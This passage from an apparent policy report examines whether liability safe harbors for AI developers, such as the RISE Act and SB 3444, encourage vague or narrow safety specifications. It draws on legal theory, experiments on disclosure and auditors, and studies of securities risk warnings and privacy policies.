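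The right-hand product exists because liability jumps at the legal line, from nothing for a company just inside it to the full harm for a company just outside. Calfee and Craswell also consider a rule under which a liable company pays only for the harm that complying would have prevented. This removes the jump, so uncertainty can only reduce care.

SB 3444's all-or-nothing immunity would have created a large jump in liability, and the RISE Act's rule on late updates a much smaller one. Calfee and Craswell's reasoning implies that the larger jump should make a company more careful, but the railroad in their example can get a margin of safety only by taking more precautions. A developer that writes its own standard can get the same margin by promising less, which is usually cheaper. A severe penalty could therefore encourage the developer to weaken its promises, even though it would encourage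 extra care under a standard set by a court.

But companies do not always prefer vagueness. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov are not surprised that large, well-advised corporations lobby for clearer rules and accept less favorable ones in return. In their 2017 summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they explain that legal uncertainty harms companies when bigger departures from the law are more likely to draw enforcement. A developer might likewise avoid a vague specification and accept exact commitments to be sure its protection would hold up in court, but those commitments could still be narrow.

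### Rules, standards and safe harbors

Lawyers often describe the choice between precise and open wording as one between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes them by whether their content is set before people act, as with a rule, or afterwards, when someone applies a standard to what they did. A promise to ask a model the same 200 questions before every release works like a rule, whereas a promise to test "as appropriate" works like a standard, because a court would have to decide after an injury what testing had been appropriate.

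Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate matter, which is useful for measuring specifications because length and detail can mislead. A specification with twenty pages on committees and reporting lines may still leave the decisive question, whether to release a dangerous model, unanswered until after something has gone wrong. Kaplow also discusses how rules can cover too much or too little. A narrow specification is a rule that covers too little, perhaps because its developer wanted it to.

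A later paper with the same title, *Rules versus Standards*, extends this framework to cases where the regulator does not know companies' compliance costs. Under a standard, the regulator learns about those costs by watching what companies do, so a large company has a reason to do less than it should now to get a milder requirement later. The RISE Act's comparison with "industry peers" could give a leading developer the same reason to publish a model card with little detail.

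Cauble (2015), in *Safe Harbors in Tax Law*, classes safe harbors, along with presumptions, as hybrids of rules and standards. A company that meets a safe harbor's fixed conditions can rely on them, while the general law still applies to everyone else. Morse (2025), in *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, emphasizes that a safe harbor establishes only that certain conduct is lawful and doesn't settle whether other conduct is. Yet people act as though they had to meet its terms. Morse saw this during eight years as a tax lawyer, according to University of Texas School of Law's *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (2025).

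In one of Morse's examples, a government tells lobbyists that it won't question them if they spend up to $10 on food and drink for an official. Lobbyists will then tend to spend exactly $10, whether they would otherwise have spent less or more. Similarly, a developer that would have published nothing might write a specification to qualify for a safe harbor, and a developer whose specification is longer than required might shorten it.

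The Texas Education Agency created a more damaging safe harbor in 2004. It told school districts that it would not flag their special education policies for audit if no more than 8.5% of their students were in special education. Over the next decade, the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%. The agency had not formally required districts to turn children away, but administrators wanted to avoid an audit. It withdrew the policy in 2017 after a federal reprimand.

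The government set the number in both of those cases. When a developer writes its own standard, the same attraction pulls its conduct toward whatever it wrote. Morse's example of college sports is closer to this situation. In the 1990s the U.S. Department of Education treated a college's athletics program as nondiscriminatory if the proportions of male and female athletes were close to those in the student body. Some colleges added women's teams, but others met the target by cutting men's wrestling or gymnastics. A developer can similarly make its conduct match its specification by improving the conduct or by deleting promises from the specification.

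Morse is mainly concerned with people outside the safe harbor, whom employers and other intermediaries may treat as if they had broken the law. A small AI laboratory with good practices but no qualifying document could lose customers or insurance this way.

### When companies should write the plan

Letting companies write their own safety plans makes sense in industries where companies differ too much for one set of instructions to fit them all, and where regulators cannot easily define or monitor the results they want. Food processing and chemical plants are established examples. Under this approach, called management-based regulation, a company must identify the risks of its own operations, write a plan to control them, carry it out and keep records. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer analyzed the approach in 2003, and *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) applies it to AI.

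Coglianese and Crum argue that AI fits this description even better. AI tools vary widely in design and use, they change quickly, and their possible harms are too numerous for a regulator to specify in advance. An AI-assisted braking system is one exception, because a regulator can give it the same performance test as any other brake and need not rely on the manufacturer's plan. For a general-purpose model, requiring the developer to look for risks may be the only practical option.

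But a regulator that knows too little to write the rules may also know too little to recognize a weak plan. Coglianese and Crum would therefore add outside checks, in which regulators could inspect a company's records and data and auditors could review its procedures. They suggest that review by a regulator or outside auditor might have prompted more night-time testing before a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Where a type of system has already caused trouble, they would consider requiring a regulator to approve the plan itself.

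The RISE Act and SB 3444 would borrow the self-written plan but not most of those checks. They would also use the plan to qualify a company for immunity. Management-based regulation makes planning a duty and does not need to excuse a company from injury suits, so an inadequate plan brings no immunity. Even as a duty, planning has a mixed record. It has reduced some pollution and foodborne illness, but Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, considered the results too unreliable for planning to be the main tool of environmental protection.

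### A model of weak AI regulation

A weak requirement can produce less safety than no requirement. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) demonstrate this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* with a mathematical model of two companies. A generalist builds an AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. Each can pay to make the product safer, at a cost that rises with the square of its own improvement. A safer product earns more revenue, which the companies share.

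With all the cost and revenue parameters set to 1 and revenue split equally, each company adds 0.25 units of safety without regulation, for a total of 0.5. If a regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49, the generalist can stop investing, because the specialist still makes a tiny profit by meeting the requirement alone. Total safety then falls to 0.49. The generalist is better off, and the specialist loses nearly all its profit.

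Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version of the model, some floor below the unregulated level has this effect whenever both companies receive a share of the revenue. Well-placed floors can have the opposite effect. If the regulator requires at least 0.5 from the generalist and a final level of at least 1, total safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Neither would have invested that much on its own because it could not be sure the other would do its part.

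The model has limited relevance to self-declared specifications. Its regulator sets the required level of safety, which everyone can measure, and the companies always comply or leave the market. Nobody writes a document or gets sued, and there is no safe harbor. The result does suggest more generally that a legal duty on one party can lead another to do less. Under the RISE Act, for instance, a developer might rely on doctors to catch errors that it would otherwise have fixed. The paper offers no direct evidence on whether developers would weaken their specifications.

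### The case for drawing documents out

The worked example assumed that a developer would write B if there were no safe harbor. That may be wrong if, as Ramakrishnan warned, existing tort law penalizes a company for recording the dangers it finds. A safe harbor could then lead developers to write documents that would otherwise never exist.

To include this in the example, suppose that B's frank account of known dangers adds 20 to expected liability if the developer has to defend itself in court. Without a safe harbor, B then costs 70 and A costs 65, so the developer chooses the vague document. With a safe harbor, B costs 20 plus 15% of 50, or 27.5, so a frank document exposes the developer to much less liability.

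The developer would still choose A, at a cost of 6.2, because the safe harbor makes a frank specification affordable but a vague one cheaper still. If the law denies protection to documents like A, the developer chooses a protected detailed specification at 27.5 over an unprotected vague one at 65. The case for using a safe harbor to draw out documents is therefore strongest when the law sets a demanding minimum for their content, and weak when any document qualifies.

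*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic, arguing that documentation already reduces the liability of responsible developers, who can use it to show that they took reasonable care. It cites research on the nuclear industry in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that good records of governance could reduce liability and make insurance easier to obtain. If this also holds for AI, some developers have a reason to write detailed specifications even without immunity, and a safe harbor would partly reward them for what they would do anyway.

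Kierans and colleagues nonetheless see a use for limits on liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the U.S. nuclear industry must pay for radiological damage at the maximum insurance available to it. They suggest that a similar cap, combined with certification by a federal body, could encourage AI developers to adopt thorough documentation. Unlike SB 3444, their proposal would leave money for injured people, and an outside certifier could reject a specification that was too vague or narrow.

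### Predictions

The theory gives researchers several things to look for when a safe harbor takes effect:

- Scope should become narrower when protection depends on following the specification. Developers would drop risks, products or stages of development from the document, especially those where they expect to miss a commitment. The effect should be weaker where publishing is enough.
- Wording should become vaguer where the injured person has to prove a breach. "Will" would give way to "may", and numbers to adjectives.
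- Developers should avoid capability thresholds with definite consequences, since one test result can prove that a developer ignored them. Some might keep a threshold but set it higher than any model they plan to release.
- Developers should separate their legal and voluntary documents, with a short specification for the statute and fuller commitments elsewhere. Anthropic already has separate documents under SB 53, which offers no immunity, so separation alone would not show that a safe harbor was responsible.
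- Precision should increase where protection depends on it, either because the developer has to prove that it followed the specification or because courts read ambiguity against it. Without a minimum content rule, the added precision should come with narrower scope. If developers wrote equally vague specifications whoever bore the burden of proof, that would count against the theory.

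## Controlled experiments on vague promises, vague rules and paid auditors

No known experiment has asked AI developers or their lawyers to draft a safety specification under a safe harbor. Researchers have instead tested parts of the argument separately: whether people with something to hide choose vague words, whether vague instructions lead to worse work, whether giving a warning makes people feel free to behave worse, and whether auditors tell the truth about clients who pay them. Because the researchers set the rules and compared groups, they can identify causes more reliably than someone reading published frameworks. But their subjects were mostly students, and in one case small and medium-sized factories.

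### Hiding an unwelcome fact

In *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth* (2010; journal version 2011), Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters paid 96 people at Tilburg University, mostly students, to play a game in pairs. A leader and a follower each decide whether to contribute to a shared project. The project's value is low, middle or high, and only the leader knows which. The follower sees whether the leader contributed before deciding.

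When the value is middle, each player earns 90 points if both contribute and 40 if neither does. But a follower who knows the value is middle can earn 100 by letting the leader contribute alone, which leaves the leader with 30. A follower who knows only that the value is middle or high does better on average by contributing. The leader therefore has a reason to conceal a middle value.

Some pairs played without messages. In other pairs, the leader had to name a single value, which could be true or false. In a third group, the leader could also name several values, such as "middle or high", or send a blank message. Leaders who could send messages were always free to lie, so the results show how often people prefer vagueness to a lie, but not what they do when they cannot lie.

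| Leader's message | Middle value, exact messages only | Middle value, vague messages allowed | High value, vague messages allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact and true | 28% | 28% | 78% |
| Exact and false | 72% | 32% | 3% |
| Vague or blank | Not available | 40% | 19% |

With the middle value, leaders sent vague messages in place of lies, but the share of messages that stated the unwelcome fact exactly did not change.

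Followers could have learned to be suspicious of the message "middle or high", because leaders who knew the value was high usually said exactly that. Leaders who contributed said "middle or high" 15 times, and the value was high in only two of those cases. Yet followers still contributed 71% of the time after that message, not reliably less often than the 87% after a leader claimed a high value. Followers were more alert when leaders had to name one value. They contributed only about a third of the time after a leader contributed and admitted that the value was middle.

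A company's lawyers face a similar choice when a test result is embarrassing, but they have more reason than the students to avoid lying, because California's SB 53 penalizes materially false statements and the game had no penalty for lying. The comparison works best for documents that report facts, such as a model card's account of known limitations. It is weaker for a specification's promises, because the leaders only described the present and made no promises.

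The message "middle or high" was also easier to check than a promise to test "as appropriate", because it is plainly false if the value is low. The message is closer to a promise that the developer "may" take one of several actions.

The experiment differs from safety writing in two other ways. Concealing the middle value could raise the pair's total earnings, so a leader could see it as harmless, but it is harder to see concealing a dangerous product that way. Each leader also worked alone, choosing from eight messages, whereas many people work on a safety document over several months, and a colleague might just as easily delete an exact sentence as object to an evasive one.

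### Detailed and general instructions

The wording of a specification also affects the people who carry it out. Suppose a framework requires engineers to ask a model 200 questions. They can ask all 200 and record the score without pursuing a strange answer that points to another danger. An instruction to "look for serious risks" would cover the strange answer, but engineers might not know where to begin. Detailed instructions could therefore improve compliance (doing what the words require) while harming performance (doing the job well).

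Boussalis, Feldman and Smith looked for this trade-off in *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance* (2017) by asking people to edit a document. Participants received either general or detailed instructions, with or without a reference to good faith, and with or without a review of their work, for eight combinations in all. Participants could make many kinds of edits, which allowed the researchers to measure compliance and performance separately.

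Boussalis and colleagues expected detailed instructions combined with monitoring to improve compliance but harm performance and trust. They expected detailed instructions to work better with an appeal to good faith, because this combination would give people clear goals and strengthen their commitment. They found that detailed instructions led to better performance than vague ones, and they link this result to tasks like editing, in which people need information and guidance.

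This gives some support to a detailed minimum content rule, especially for companies new to safety testing. A small developer that has never tested for biological risks could learn more from a list of required tests than from the instruction in SB 3444 to provide a "high-level summary". A leading laboratory may already know more than the legislature, so it would learn less from the same list, and the list might distract it from newer risks.

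The experiment provides little evidence about strategic drafting, because the participants followed instructions that someone else had written. A developer that writes its own instructions can fill them with requirements it expects to meet anyway. The participants also had no legal protection to lose if they departed from the text. The findings therefore apply more directly to engineers using a finished specification than to lawyers deciding what to put in it.

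### Disclosure as permission

The RISE Act would grant developers immunity partly in return for warning professionals about a product's limitations. These warnings could make the professionals more careful but also make the developer less careful. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found a similar problem among advisers who disclose a conflict of interest.

Cain's dissertation, which has the same main title, reports the full results. In the experiment, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. Estimators saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for guessing its value accurately. Advisers examined the jar closely and suggested a value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. In one version of this conflict of interest, the advice came with a note explaining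 how the adviser was paid, and in another it did not.

The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers suggested $16.48 when their interests matched the estimators', $20.16 when they had an undisclosed conflict of interest, and $24.16 when the conflict was disclosed. Estimators did not discount the advice enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and their average error rose from $5.14 without disclosure to $6.69 with it.

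Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. An adviser may feel that misleading someone is fair once that person has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. Or the adviser may expect the estimator to discount the advice and exaggerate to compensate.

The coin jars were a flawed test because even unbiased advisers tended to guess too low, so inflated advice could be closer to the truth by accident. A follow-up in the dissertation used the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses, which people could judge better. It also paired each adviser with the same estimator for four rounds, so that reputation could matter. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested an average of $236,137 when the conflict was hidden and $255,394 when they had to disclose it. Disclosure made almost no difference when interests were aligned ($204,331 without it and $204,640 with it), so disclosure does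 not seem to inflate advice by itself.

Later work supports the effect on advisers more strongly than the harm to the people they advise. In 2019 Sunita Sah directly replicated the main study from Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure, but both studies found little or no evidence that disclosure made the recipients' estimates higher or less accurate.

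Results from other experiments differ on when disclosure backfires. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge research suggesting that feedback, sanctions and professional norms can reduce the problem, but reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious. Cain is defending earlier work here, but the point is fair. Reputation may not solve the problem either. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, advisers who could build a reputation showed little bias until the experimenters introduced disclosure.

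Moral licensing is also in some doubt. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports three failures to reproduce a different finding, that people become less generous after writing about their own good qualities. The largest attempt had 940 participants. These failures do not undermine the coin-jar result, because advisers could have exaggerated for purely strategic reasons.

*Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments with real money at stake and provides the most useful qualification for AI developers. Disclosure could help when advisers were able to avoid the conflict of interest. A developer can often fix a weakness instead of publishing it, so a duty to list weaknesses might encourage repairs. Where no repair is available, publishing a warning might make the company more comfortable selling the product as it is.

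None of the advisers received legal protection in exchange for disclosure, and they disclosed a motive rather than a danger. Each adviser also gave the warning and decided how far to exaggerate. In a company, lawyers may write the warnings while engineers decide how much to test, so the engineers may not share any sense of permission the lawyers gain. Immunity could have a broader effect because it changes what the whole company stands to lose.

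### Auditors chosen by the companies they check

Independent checks are a common answer to evasive self-reporting, but their reliability depends on how the auditor is hired. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this over two years in the Indian state of Gujarat, where state rules required certain factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. The rules barred auditors from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to withdraw certification for false reports. But each plant chose its own auditor and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper audit usually cost.

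The sample contained 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the existing arrangement. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, without warning.
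- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but when the engineers repeated the measurements, they found 59% of plants over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention.

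Across all pollutants, ordinary auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new arrangement cut that share by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants where they had the new terms, so better selection of auditors does not explain the drop. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not separate the effects of each. However, reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus contributed.

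Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower at plants under the new system about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Duflo and colleagues connect this pattern to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

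The lesson about auditors' pay applies fairly directly to Illinois's SB 315. Under that law, the auditor's fee can't depend on the result, but the developer hires the auditor and can choose a different one later, so an auditor that wants more work has a reason to be lenient. Proposals such as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which would encourage audits by reducing penalties for violations that companies find, disclose and correct, also depend on auditors reporting what they see.

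The pollution result is harder to apply to AI developers' promises. The state had set numerical limits, and a second team could measure the same chimney within days, but a vague promise has no number to recheck. A plant with an honest auditor also couldn't raise its own pollution limit, whereas an AI developer could rewrite a promise it was failing to keep.

Gujarat's regulator approved the changes and joined the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. Illinois could also try assigning auditors at random when its audits begin. But it would have far fewer companies to compare, so even a difference as large as Gujarat's might be hard to distinguish from chance.

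## Measured changes in securities warnings and privacy policies

Company lawyers have written risk warnings and privacy policies under legal pressure for decades, and researchers have compared thousands of these documents. The researchers can't control the conditions as they could in an experiment, but the drafters are professionals with a lot of money at stake. Risk warnings can earn a company protection from lawsuits, much as a list of known limitations would under the RISE Act. Privacy policies are mostly like frameworks under California's SB 53, because in both cases a regulator can penalize a company for breaking its own promises.

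### A safe harbor for forecasts

A company that publishes a forecast risks a shareholder lawsuit if the forecast turns out to be wrong. In 1995 Congress decided that these suits were discouraging companies from discussing the future, and it created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, such as sales forecasts and plans. Rosen (2007), in *The Statutory Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements*, lists three ways a company can qualify: it labels the statement as forward-looking and attaches meaningful warnings, it shows that the statement was too minor to matter to investors, or the shareholders fail to prove that it knew the statement was false.

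Only the route through warnings depends much on drafting. The act requires "meaningful cautionary statements" that identify important factors that could change the results, but it doesn't define "meaningful". *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014) traces how Congress and the courts have interpreted the word. A congressional report on the act ruled out stock wording and called for substantive information about realistic risks. Courts have since denied protection to warnings that were cursory, stayed the same while the risks changed, or were too cryptic for an average investor. A company does not have to predict the particular problem that makes its forecast wrong.

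Suppose a drug company forecasts record sales. A warning that "competition and economic conditions may affect our results" could apply to almost any business and might not protect the company. It would be safer to write that a rival expects approval for a competing drug in March and could take a third of the company's sales. The safe harbor therefore sets a kind of minimum for what a warning must contain, which judges apply after the forecast has failed.

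Because judges apply the test afterwards, companies can't be sure of their protection. In *Asher v. Baxter International* (2004), a federal appeals court let a suit continue past its opening stage despite the company's warnings. Until then, companies had issued forecasts with some confidence that courts would dismiss such suits early. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, many people feared that the ruling had closed the safe harbor.

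Courts also disagree about whether meaningful warnings protect a company that knew its forecast was false. Horwich, in *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements*, argues that they do, because the statute makes such warnings a complete defense. On that reading, a company that describes the risks well is immune even if its forecast was a deliberate falsehood. The RISE Act would not allow this.

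### Warnings from companies likely to face suits

Nelson and Pritchard found that the companies most worried about lawsuits generally wrote stronger warnings, nearly the opposite of what we would expect if legal protection mainly encouraged evasive writing. They estimated each company's yearly chance of facing a securities class action from facts such as its size, share price and how heavily investors traded its shares. They then sampled 181 companies that had ranked in the riskiest 10% in at least one year, and 112 that had always ranked in the least risky 60%.

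The researchers followed both groups' annual reports from 1996 to 2010. At first companies could choose whether to publish warnings, and the safe harbor was their main legal reason to do so. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring most public companies to disclose their risks annually.

Nelson and Pritchard counted the words in each warning and estimated how many years of schooling a person would need to understand it on one reading. They also measured how much each company copied from its previous report. They listed every run of three adjacent words in each year's text, then divided the number of runs found in both texts by the number found in either. Identical texts score 1, while warnings from two different companies score about 0.02 on average.

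| Median warning | Lower-risk companies, 1996–2004 | Higher-risk companies, 1996–2004 | Lower-risk companies, 2005–2010 | Higher-risk companies, 2005–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words (approximate) | 240 | 2,250 | 2,600 | 5,400 |
| Similarity to the previous year | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Years of schooling needed | 23.0 | 21.4 | 20.9 | 21.7 |

While warnings were voluntary, higher-risk companies wrote far more than lower-risk ones, copied less and used somewhat simpler language. These differences remained after accounting for company size, growth and the style of the rest of the report. After 2005, lower-risk companies largely caught up in readability and in how much they updated their warnings, but still wrote about half as much.

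This supports the prediction that companies draft more carefully when their protection depends on the quality of the drafting. It also suggests a weakness in relying on a safe harbor alone, since lower-risk companies had little to gain from protection and wrote little until the SEC required warnings. An AI developer that considers a successful lawsuit unlikely might also write little, even if offered immunity.

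None of the three measures captures specificity. A company could add a thousand words about recessions and earthquakes without telling investors anything new. But the extra length seems to have carried some information. During the voluntary period, higher-risk companies that published longer warnings than expected had more volatile share prices over the following year. The same was not true of lower-risk companies.

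The study can't isolate the effect of the safe harbor, because its data begin after the 1995 act. Companies facing more lawsuits may simply have had more risks to describe. Companies that used more forward-looking language elsewhere in their reports also wrote longer, more readable warnings and copied less. This result points more directly to the safe harbor, which protects only statements about the future. But a company with an uncertain future might write more forecasts and more warnings even without the safe harbor.

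Companies also kept reusing boilerplate. Even among higher-risk companies, the typical warning shared more than half of its three-word sequences with the previous year's. Managers revised their discussion of financial results much more, with a median similarity of about 0.32. Companies added words to their warnings when their risk of being sued rose, but they did not detectably copy less or use simpler language. They did not remove warnings when the risk fell.

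Companies have little legal reason to trim their risk warnings. Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability* quotes a statement from a 2024 ruling that courts seldom uphold fraud claims based on the text of a risk warning, though some succeed. Among higher-risk companies, the median warning grew from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010. A developer has more reason to trim the promises in a safety specification, because it has to keep them.

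### Whether protection brought out more forecasts

Congress wanted more forecasts as well as better warnings. Soon after the act passed, the SEC observed that companies were not using the safe harbor to improve the quality or quantity of their statements about the future. One explanation, from FindLaw's *Securities Litigation*, is that courts had not yet said how the safe harbor worked. Nelson and Pritchard, however, cite a later study of high-technology companies, which found that they were significantly more likely to publish forecasts after the act than before it.

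Compulsory warnings may also have encouraged companies to publish forward-looking statements. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (2022) compared companies that had disclosed risks voluntarily with those that began only when the SEC required it. The second group published more forward-looking statements after the change. The researchers attribute this to managers feeling less exposed to lawsuits, but acknowledge complaints that boilerplate overloads readers.

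There is some evidence that the protection is real. Earlier research had found that companies using a more positive tone were more likely to face shareholder suits. *When are Firms Sued for Qualitative Disclosures?* (Cazier, Merkley and Treu, 2020) examined statements made in words rather than figures and found that this relationship was significantly weaker for statements about the future than for other statements, as one would expect if the safe harbor discouraged suits. However, predictions are also harder to prove false than statements of fact, so the safe harbor may not explain the whole difference.

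A company could respond by phrasing good news as an expectation. "We expect the new plant to run safely" is easier to defend than "the new plant runs safely". The finding about lawsuits shows why a lawyer might prefer the first sentence, but it doesn't show how often companies reword statements this way.

### Privacy promises and deception

American privacy law gives companies a different reason to avoid precise wording. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A company that promises not to share customers' data and then shares it violates this ban, even if no law required the promise.

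Suppose three retailers each keep customers' location records for two years. The first promised to delete them after 30 days, so the FTC can compare the promise with the practice. The second promised to keep records "as long as necessary" and can argue that two years was necessary. The third said nothing about deletion. All three treated their customers alike, but the retailer that made the precise promise is the easiest to penalize.

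A company that leaves a practice out of its privacy policy still takes some legal risk. The FTC can treat a misleading omission as deceptive or challenge a practice as unfair, whatever the policy says, and some laws require companies to publish particular facts. But companies generally have an incentive to disclose less. Chen, Fang and colleagues note in *Fighting the Fog* that businesses have no reason to make specific disclosures that might restrict how they use data later, and that failing to disclose a practice does not by itself prohibit it.

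Vagueness can also weaken a policy inside the company. Bradley, in *Privacy Policy Indeterminacy*, points out that the people who most often interpret a privacy policy are employees deciding whether a new project is consistent with it. The policy restrains them only if it would require them to protect customers' data even when read in the company's favor. An engineer consulting a vague safety specification before a release could be in a similar position.

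The US–EU Safe Harbor offered a more direct reward. From 2000 until the EU's highest court struck it down in 2015, it let American companies receive personal data from Europe if they publicly committed to a set of privacy principles. *Self-Regulation and Competition in Privacy Policies* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2016) examined 249 policies and found that only 27% claimed to comply with a specific outside guideline, such as the Safe Harbor. The policies that did were generally inconsistent with the guideline's requirements.

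Companies could claim to comply and still publish a policy that didn't, which is a reason to check the policy's text before granting protection. But the result combines several guidelines and doesn't show that the prospect of a legal reward made any policy worse.

### How researchers measure vagueness

The simplest method is to count vague words. Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues (2016), in *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation*, identified 40 such terms by hand and sorted them into four groups:

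- conditions, such as "as needed" and "appropriate"
- generalizations, such as "typically" and "primarily"
- words of possibility, such as "may" and "likely"
- loose quantities, such as "some" and "various"

They then developed a score for comparing how vague whole policies are and used software to apply it. They wanted to help regulators find poor policies quickly and to test whether government-mandated notices are less ambiguous than those the market produces.

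Checking a text against a word list is quick and easy, and this list would catch both the "may" in SB 3444 and the "as appropriate" that SaferAI's reviewers noticed in AI companies' frameworks. But it can badly misclassify sentences. It would flag "We may give your email address to the two delivery companies named below" because of the "may", even though the sentence specifies what might be shared and with whom. It would also miss "We share information with partners", which gives the customer almost no information.

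In *VASH*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by scoring how general each term is. Their software arranges 8,229 terms in a hierarchy, so that "information" scores as vaguer than "email address". It also lowers a general term's vagueness score when the policy explains the term with examples. About 86% of the 44 people who tested the results agreed that the terms it identified had affected how vague they found a sentence.

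One policy promised not to sell or rent personal data to third parties for marketing. The readers rated this sentence clear or neutral, but the software rated it highly vague. A legal expert agreed with the software's rating because the policy did not define "personal data" or "marketing purposes". Yet a company that sold its customer list to an advertiser would plainly have broken the promise, so an outsider can sometimes identify a breach even when the software rates a promise highly vague.

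Zhou and colleagues note that people often disagree when they label sentences for vagueness. In one of their comparisons, 43% of people thought one sentence was vaguer, 36% chose the other and 20% could not decide. Even legal experts often disagree about what a privacy policy means.

Readability formulas count features such as long words and long sentences, so a policy that said in short, simple words that a company could use data however it liked would score very well. *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies* found that readers did not perform better with policies that had better readability scores. *Decoding the Legalese* (2026) scored clarity and detail separately and found that public bodies' policies were relatively clear but gave limited detail about how the organizations used and protected data.

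### Longer policies after Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began enforcing in May 2018, specifies what a company's privacy policy must cover and requires "clear and plain language". Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue. The law is a good test of how companies rewrite their documents when a minimum content rule carries large penalties.

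*The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2018) compared archived versions of 6,278 English-language privacy policies from before and after GDPR enforcement began. The policies came from two slightly overlapping sets of websites, one popular in EU countries and the other popular worldwide. Software labeled each passage by subject and detail, and the researchers used those labels to check the policies for seven of the law's requirements and eight aspects of specificity.

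| Change after the GDPR | EU set | Global set |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | +35% | +25% |
| Began to meet a requirement (average share of policies) | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Stopped meeting a requirement (average share of policies) | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| Became more specific | 25.2% | 19.4% |
| Became less specific | 22.7% | 17.8% |

Coverage improved most for subjects that policies had often left out. In the EU set, for example, coverage of how long companies keep data improved by 52%. But covering a subject did not guarantee a useful statement about it. More than 58% of the policies that improved their coverage of data retention were still not fully specific about the purpose of keeping the data.

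Linden and colleagues attribute the losses in specificity to companies trying to cover more practices in more general terms. One organization added a passage saying that it might release information when the law required it or when it judged release "reasonably necessary", without specifying what information. The passage lowered the organization's score, but it may have made the policy more complete by disclosing a practice that the old version had left out.

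The scoring also rated a policy higher on some questions about purpose if it listed more of the possible reasons for collecting or sharing data. A company that reserved the right to use data for almost everything could therefore appear more specific than one that promised to use it for a single purpose, so the small balance in favor of specificity is weak evidence that companies accepted tighter limits.

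The GDPR also reaches companies outside Europe that serve people there, so the global set isn't a clean comparison group. Even so, the law almost certainly caused much of the rewriting. More than 45% of the policies changed between March and July 2018, around when the law took effect, and EU policies changed more than the others. The law's effect on clarity was mixed.

The longer record shows even less improvement. Zhou and colleagues applied their software to 75,145 policies from 2016 to 2025. The average policy grew from about 60 sentences to 67, and the number of sentences that explained a general term rose from 6.7 to 7.7. Average vagueness fell only from 82.13 to 81.99 on a 100-point scale. Only about half of all updates made a policy less vague. The share of updates that added explanations rose from 23% in 2017 to 46% in 2019, soon after the GDPR took effect, but fell again after 2020.

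Hospitals and health care companies had the least vague privacy policies in the same dataset. Zhou and colleagues think this reflects strict rules on health data. An older before-and-after study that Linden and colleagues cite found that a US health privacy law had made policies at nine health care websites more descriptive but harder to read. Both results could be right, since a precise account of medical records may need long sentences and technical terms.

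### Required words and fixed forms

Lawmakers can leave room for vagueness by using unclear terms. The California Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect in 2020, requires businesses to disclose whether they "sell" personal information, and defines selling to include exchanges for "other valuable consideration". A year later, Chen and colleagues studied the policies of 95 popular websites. Some businesses said they did not sell data, while others with apparently similar practices said their sharing might count as a sale.

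Most of the disclosures were tailored to each business, so copied boilerplate was not the main problem. Differences in wording still affected how well 364 surveyed Californians understood what would happen to their data. A company that reads "sell" narrowly might be drafting strategically or unsure what the legislature meant.

A fixed form removes most of this freedom. A 1999 law requires US banks to give customers a privacy notice, and regulators provide a standardized two-page form for it. The form lists up to seven kinds of data sharing in a table. For each kind, the bank states whether it shares data that way and whether the customer can limit it, which leaves little room for vague terms such as "as appropriate." Researchers tested the design with consumers for accuracy and ease of reading.

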